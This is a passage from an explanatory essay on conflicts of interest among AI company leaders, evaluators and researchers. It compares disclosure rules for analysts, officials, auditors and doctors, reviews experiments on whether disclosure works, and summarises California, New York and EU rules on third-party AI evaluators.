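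Under those rules, analysts must certify that a report reflects their personal views and state whether any of their pay depends on those views. The report must disclose whether the analyst or anyone in the analyst's household has a financial interest in the company. Firms must generally stop analysts from trading against their own recommendations.

Certification would catch a lab leader who says one thing in public and another in private, as Blodget did, but it wouldn't address sincere optimism, which is probably the more common problem at AI companies. The trading rule looks more useful because it would stop executives from selling shares days after predicting a breakthrough. It would need an exception for people who have almost all their savings in one company and reasonably want to diversify.

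The comparison has limits, because analysts present themselves as impartial advisers, whereas everyone knows that a chief executive favours the company. But analysts are useful to study because they make thousands of similar forecasts. In 1999 the finance researchers Roni Michaely and Kent Womack found that newly listed shares performed worse when the analysts recommending them worked for the bank that had arranged the sale than when they worked elsewhere. Todd's results are too few to rule out a similar bias among AI company leaders.

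### Bets in public

Altman can't be proved wrong, because a "plausible" event may or may not happen. A public bet forces the forecaster to be more precise. At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI two months earlier, made such a bet with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. They listed ten tasks, including understanding a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

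Brundage risked $20,000 to gain $2,000, a bet that breaks even at a probability of 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, so he presumably thought his chance of winning was higher than that. The money goes to charity, so neither man can get rich by being right, but either can lose a noticeable amount by being wrong. Both are also betting under their own names, so each knows who is on the other side. Someone betting against an anonymous Polymarket user has none of these protections.

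Someone still has to decide who won a bet, and people can agree more easily on whether a program has bugs than on whether a discovery is of Nobel calibre. A threshold of eight out of ten tasks is hard to meet if the last few are matters of taste. A single bet is also a weak test of anyone's judgement. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the ecologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over ten years. Simon won, but he would have lost in many other ten-year periods.

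A public bet can turn into a conflict later. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The test checks whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. Ten years later Kurzweil joined Google, which could build the winning machine. The stake of $10,000 each is too small to matter to Google, and he and Google both want the machine to succeed. A current employee who bet publicly that their own company would fail would be in a much worse position, even if the stake were small and the winnings went to a good charity. Scored forecasts without money avoid that problem and can cover many more questions.

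### If insiders kept quiet

A rule that stopped lab staff from making predictions would remove some hype, but also some of the best-informed warnings. On the weekend when OpenAI declared its intern goal met, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers of faster AI progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. Outsiders can make the same argument, but without having seen the systems he was describing.

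Sceptics answer that such warnings are also advertising, because a company that calls its technology dangerous is telling investors that it is powerful. That may be true of vague statements, but it is harder to believe of a call for mandatory rules and a slowdown, which would probably delay the company's products. A forecast generally deserves more weight when the forecaster would lose money if others believed it.

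Todd's results are also a reason for staff not to stay silent. If only people without a stake had spoken over those 18 months, the public would have heard mostly from the groups that underestimated progress the most. Governments that relied on those groups would have had less time to prepare. Insiders would probably have kept sharing their expectations privately with investors, who would then have known more than everyone else.

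Owning shares in an AI company can discourage staff from criticising it, as well as encourage them to boast about it. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take anyone's shares. A year after he left, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI development could go badly wrong within a few years.

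## Does disclosing a conflict of interest work, and who enforces it?

*The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, says that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. Disclosure is inexpensive and lets people keep their shares, clients and jobs. Its main weakness is that disclosure alone leaves the stake in place, whereas a ban makes people give up either the stake or the work.

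The disclosure rules for US officials, company auditors and medical researchers differ in what people must declare, who sees it, how soon they must declare it, and what happens if they don't.

### Officials

US federal law uses both bans and disclosure. A criminal statute bars officials, including the government's AI testers, from working on matters that affect their own finances. Violations can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if wilful. Officials can get a waiver if they disclose the investment to whoever appointed them and that person decides it is too small to be likely to affect their work.

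David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, received two such waivers, one for each subject. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, he and his firm had sold more than $200 million of related investments, of which at least $85 million was his own. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. His public filings classed 438 of those as software or hardware companies, so a reader who searched the filings for AI companies would have missed most of them. Sacks disputed the article and said he had followed the ethics rules. Almost every software company now sells something it calls AI, so what a declaration reveals depends heavily on the categories it uses.

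Prosecutors seldom use the criminal statute. The Office of Government Ethics' yearly survey of prosecutions under all the federal conflict-of-interest laws usually lists fewer than 20 cases, in a government with more than two million civilian employees. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal found that over six years more than 2,600 officials had reported investments in companies that were lobbying their agencies. Most of these investments were probably legal, because the statute applies only to officials who take part in a specific matter.

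The STOCK Act of 2012 mainly requires disclosure. Members of Congress and senior officials must report share trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days. The usual penalty for a late report is $200, or 2% of the profit on a trade that makes $10,000. By early 2023, Business Insider had counted 78 members of Congress who had recently reported trades late or not at all.

Financial disclosure reports can still be useful. In February 2020 Senator Richard Burr, who had been receiving briefings on the new coronavirus, sold between $628,000 and $1.7 million of shares a week before the market fell. Reporters found the sales in his filings, and he stepped aside as chairman of the intelligence committee during the investigation that followed. The Justice Department closed the case without charges.

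### Auditors

The rules for company auditors are mostly bans. They forbid auditors to own clients' shares, and they require the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over after five years and stay away for another five. Disclosure within the accounting firm exists mainly to enforce these bans, since the firm needs to know what its partners own to check whether they hold clients' shares.

An SEC investigation published in January 2000 showed that self-reporting alone worked badly at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. When the firm asked its 2,698 US partners to report their own breaches of the independence rules, 1,301 admitted at least one. Investigators then checked a random sample of partners against financial records and found that 77.5% had left out at least one breach. Using both the self-reports and the sample, they estimated that about 86.5% of partners had broken the rules.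 The offenders included six of the 11 senior partners who oversaw the firm's independence programme.

Many of the breaches were minor, such as a bank account or insurance policy with a client, and the investigation didn't show that they had changed any audits. Later that year the SEC relaxed the rules for staff and relatives with no connection to an audit. It also pushed the largest firms to track their partners' investments automatically. Both changes were sensible, since most partners had broken the earlier ban.

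Penalties for breaches vary widely. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle two SEC cases about personal relationships. One partner had spent more than $100,000 on entertainment and gifts for a client's finance chief and his family, and another had been romantically involved with a client's chief accounting officer. Scott London, a KPMG partner, gave a friend confidential information about clients for cash and gifts, including a Rolex. He went to prison for 14 months, and KPMG had to resign as auditor of two companies.

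The total penalties a regulator imposes can be a misleading measure of how strictly it polices conflicts of interest. The US audit board imposed about $35 million in penalties in 2024, but $25 million of that came from KPMG's Dutch firm, mostly because staff had cheated on training exams.

### Medical researchers

Medical journals ask authors to declare payments from companies with an interest in their research. For a long time, editors had little way to check the answers. But since 2014, the US government has published Open Payments, a database in which drug and device companies must report what they pay doctors. Editors can check a doctor's answers against these reports, which don't depend on the doctor's memory or honesty.

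Researchers who compared disclosures in papers with the payments database found large gaps. Wayant and colleagues (2018) looked at 344 cancer doctors who had written up trials of newly approved drugs, and found that about a third had not fully disclosed payments from the company sponsoring the trial. Ziai and colleagues (2018) studied the 100 doctors who received the most money from ten makers of surgical and medical devices. They declared the conflict in only 37% of their relevant papers, but because they were the highest-paid doctors, this is weak evidence about ordinary doctors. The database also contains mistakes, and people can disagree about which payments are relevant to a paper.

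The best-known case involves José Baselga, then chief medical officer of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In September 2018 the New York Times and ProPublica used the database to show that he had received millions of dollars from companies and had declared no industry ties in about 60% of his papers since 2013. He resigned within days. Four months later the drug company AstraZeneca hired him to run its cancer research.

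Journals usually respond to a missing declaration by publishing a correction. Companies that fail to report payments properly to the Open Payments database can be fined, but this is rare. The first settlement came in 2020, six years after the database opened, when the device maker Medtronic paid $1.1 million.

| Rule | What people declare | Who sees it, and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conflict statute | Investments for which they want a waiver | The appointing official, before the work | Up to five years in prison for doing the work without one |
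| STOCK Act | Share trades over $1,000 | The public, within 45 days | $200 for a late report |
| Auditor independence | Investments, to check against a ban | The firm, continuously | Fines, suspension or dismissal |
| Medical journals | Payments related to the paper | Readers, on publication | Usually a correction |
| Open Payments | Companies' payments to doctors | The public, the following year | Fines on the company for each missing payment |

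*Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews research on whether publishing payments changes doctors' behaviour, and the results are mixed. After Massachusetts passed a disclosure law, doctors there prescribed less of several kinds of drug, including cheap generic versions, so some patients may have gone without useful medicine. The federal disclosure law had little effect on the average payment. In states that published payments, companies paid less to doctors who had been accepting under $100 and more to those accepting over $100. Perhaps publicity deterred doctors who had little to lose by refusing payments, while those with lucrative arrangements kept accepting them.

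### The coin jar experiment

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) provides the best-known evidence that disclosure can make advice worse. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full.

The researchers had 147 students guess the value of coins in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. Some students were estimators and the rest were advisers. The advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They then wrote down a suggested value for an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

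Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so they wanted the estimators to be right. Advisers in the other two groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Estimators advised by one of these two groups read a note in large bold type, just under the adviser's suggestion, explaining how the adviser was paid. Estimators advised by the other group didn't know how their adviser was paid.

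Advisers could also earn a small bonus for an accurate private estimate, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they advised. The average jar held $18.16.

| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
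| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

When advisers' conflict of interest was hidden, their suggestions exceeded their private estimates by $3.32 on average. When the conflict was disclosed to the estimators they advised, the difference was $7.10. The estimators were more suspicious of the advice and set their guesses about $2.50 further below the suggestions, but this did not offset the $4 rise in the suggestions.

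Cain and his co-authors give two explanations for the worse advice. In the first, strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate what they say because they expect a warned listener to discount it. In the second, moral licensing, advisers feel less guilty about misleading somebody who has had fair warning.

Estimators may have discounted too little because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The suggestions strongly affected their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

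In the coin jar experiment, disclosure clearly increased estimators' errors, but the changes in both sides' earnings narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied so much that the typical error was still larger than without disclosure.

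A second experiment addressed some of these problems. In it, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers suggested about $204,000 on average when both sides wanted accuracy, $236,000 when a conflict was hidden and $255,000 when it was disclosed. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their guesses more accurate.

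Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that people who are told about an adviser's conflict of interest can still discount the advice too little to make up for how much worse it is. Showing them biased and unbiased advice side by side helped. For AI, this suggests that a second evaluator's result may protect readers better than a longer statement about the first evaluator's funding.

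### When disclosure helps

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can refuse a conflict of interest, which they could not do in the coin jar experiment.

The first experiment reproduced the earlier result with a new task. Advisers knew that 409 dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised had to guess the number and could see only a small corner of the grid. Advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. On average, they exaggerated by 29 dots when their pay was secret and by 92 when they had to disclose it. The people they advised earned an average of $1.37 without disclosure and $0.65 with it.

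The researchers then let another set of advisers choose between being paid $5 if the other person guessed accurately and $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. When the choice was secret, 63% chose the $10 option, which created a conflict of interest, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to eight, and the share of accurate guesses rose from 14% to 35%.

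In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict when it was secret, 16% when they had to disclose it, and 23% when disclosure was optional. Optional disclosure probably reduced acceptance as much as it did because the researchers told people when their adviser had chosen not to disclose. Readers of an AI test report, however, may not notice that a funding statement is missing.

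Disclosure seems to help mainly by persuading people to avoid conflicts of interest. AI evaluators can easily avoid some conflicts, such as bets on the models they test. But if an evaluator needs a company's permission to see its models, disclosing that dependence doesn't remove it.

Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, or when the people they advise can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to spot. In one, advisers knew a narrow range containing the true value, and many gave advice outside it, so feedback often made it obvious that they had lied. In another, the system automatically punished bad advisers whenever the person they advised chose to use sanctions. A doctor who prescribes too many opioids, by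 contrast, may sincerely believe that the patients need them.

This is a good objection, and it applies to many AI evaluations. Suppose an evaluator judges that a model is "unlikely" to help someone build a weapon. If that judgment is wrong, readers may never learn whether the cause was bias, bad luck or an honest mistake. A benchmark score is easier to check because others can rerun the test. Cain has a stake in this argument too, since he is defending his best-known finding. The article lists no conflicts of interest for its authors, which is normal because journals mostly ask about money.

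Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Cain and Banker describe research in which people felt they had to follow advice they distrusted, because rejecting it would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure weakened when they could decide in private. Readers of a published report can decide in private, but a government official meeting with an evaluator may feel the same pressure as a patient whose doctor discloses a conflict.

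### What AI laws require

California and New York have passed laws that make large AI developers publish information about outside evaluators. The laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires each of these companies to publish a safety framework describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the company releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law does not say what makes an evaluator independent. A company could comply by reporting that an outside firm had tested the model for two weeks, without mentioning that it had paid the firm or owned part of it.

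A draft of the bill from that August was stricter. It had a section on independent third-party audits, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), but the legislature dropped the audits before passing the bill.

The law forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. A company that called an evaluator independent while secretly controlling it might break this rule, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The rule doesn't apply to evaluators.

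Companies may redact trade secrets from the documents the law requires, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could check it later. These requirements wouldn't automatically cover a separate report by an outside evaluator, such as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same words about evaluators and also leaves independence undefined. But it requires a privately held developer to give the state a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, while a publicly traded developer need only list owners of at least 50%. Federal securities law makes most large shareholders of public companies identify themselves. Neither rule would reveal that an evaluator's employee owned $500,000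 of shares in a company worth billions.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under that state's law, up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and private citizens can't sue under the act. Even the smallest company covered by these laws takes in $1 million in less than a day. Neither law requires a company to disclose an evaluator's conflict of interest, so the attorneys general can penalise a company for leaving one out only if the omission makes something else the company said misleading.

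New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state could not have fined anybody under it by December 2026. California's law has applied since the start of 2026. That February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this. Only California's attorney general could take the company to court under the law.

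Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign it and develop the most powerful models should normally have independent outside evaluators test them. There are exceptions, such as when a company has searched and found nobody qualified. The code says evaluators should have "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it does not specify what this means in practice. They think it could mean anything from sending a model questions to examining its inner workings, depending on which of the code's standards applies. A financially independent evaluator might therefore still have too little access to find a problem.

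The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €30 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €900 million. A fine that large could deter a company that a $1 million penalty can't, but only if the Commission is willing to impose it.

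Evaluators can ignore the advice addressed to them without penalty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), says that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can decide whether they need further independent tests. This advice is more directly useful than anything in the two state laws.

### What AI researchers declare

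Much of the published research on AI models first appears at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has asked authors since 2020 to declare who funded their work and any related financial interests. Authors add this statement only to the final version, because reviewers judge papers without knowing who wrote them. This anonymity protects unknown authors from prejudice, but reviewers must also decide whether to accept a paper without knowing whether a developer paid for it. The organisers also have no public database of AI companies' payments to check the statements against.

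Some authors disclose far more than they have to. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) describes a benchmark for office tasks such as reading spreadsheets and querying databases. All three authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and the 11 systems they tested include some from competitors. Iterate.ai paid the full $245.99 cost of running the models. They say they received no credits, discounts or early access from any vendor, and that they didn't notify the vendors or give them a chance to reply.

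The test's developers also explain why some reassurances are weak. They didn't rank any of Iterate.ai's own systems, but they say this doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because they used those systems to build the test and it may suit some designs better than others. An Iterate.ai employee controlled the questions held in reserve, which the developers have now used up. Readers can't check the test because it is private, and the developers concede that their safeguards don't sufficiently answer this objection.

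The statement gives readers good reasons to be cautious but no way to estimate how far off the scores might be. Stenstrom and colleagues offer a partial check by attaching a digital fingerprint of the test materials to each published plan for a test run. Anyone who later changed the answers without recording it would produce a different fingerprint, which makes this kind of cheating detectable without relying on the authors' honesty. The fingerprint can't show that the questions were fair to begin with.

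### Records, penalties and deadlines

Nobody has tested the features of disclosure rules one at a time, so the comparison between professions can't show exactly how much each one contributes. The most convincing evidence is for having an independent record to check disclosures against. PricewaterhouseCoopers' partners did not report breaches that financial records revealed, and Baselga's missing declarations were discovered because the companies had reported the payments. Kalshi's questions about traders' employers also depend on honest answers unless the exchange can check them.

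Penalties matter too, but as with secret bets, they deter people only if they outweigh the gain after allowing for the chance of escaping detection. The threat of losing a career may be enough, while a correction in a journal is hardly a penalty at all. Companies can have much more to gain. If a flattering evaluation raised the value of a $100 billion company by 1%, its owners would gain $1 billion, and a $1 million fine would not deter them even if they were certain to pay it.

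Large penalties work better with bans than with disclosure alone. An auditor who owns a client's shares has broken a rule, and the firm can make them sell. A doctor who declares a payment, or a stock analyst who declares a shareholding, has followed the rules and may keep the money or shares and the influence that comes with them. The experiments suggest that disclosure may even make such people less careful, unless having to declare a stake persuades them to give it up.

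Disclosure also has to come before people rely on the advice. Epoch AI revealed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath only after mathematicians had written the problems, too late for them to refuse. Open Payments can be even slower, because a payment made in January isn't published until the middle of the following year. Bets on AI results need much faster reporting. An evaluator could buy contracts on a model's score in the morning and collect the winnings that afternoon. Under a 45-day deadline like the STOCK Act's, the people on the other side might not find out that they had bet against an evaluator until six weeks after they lost.
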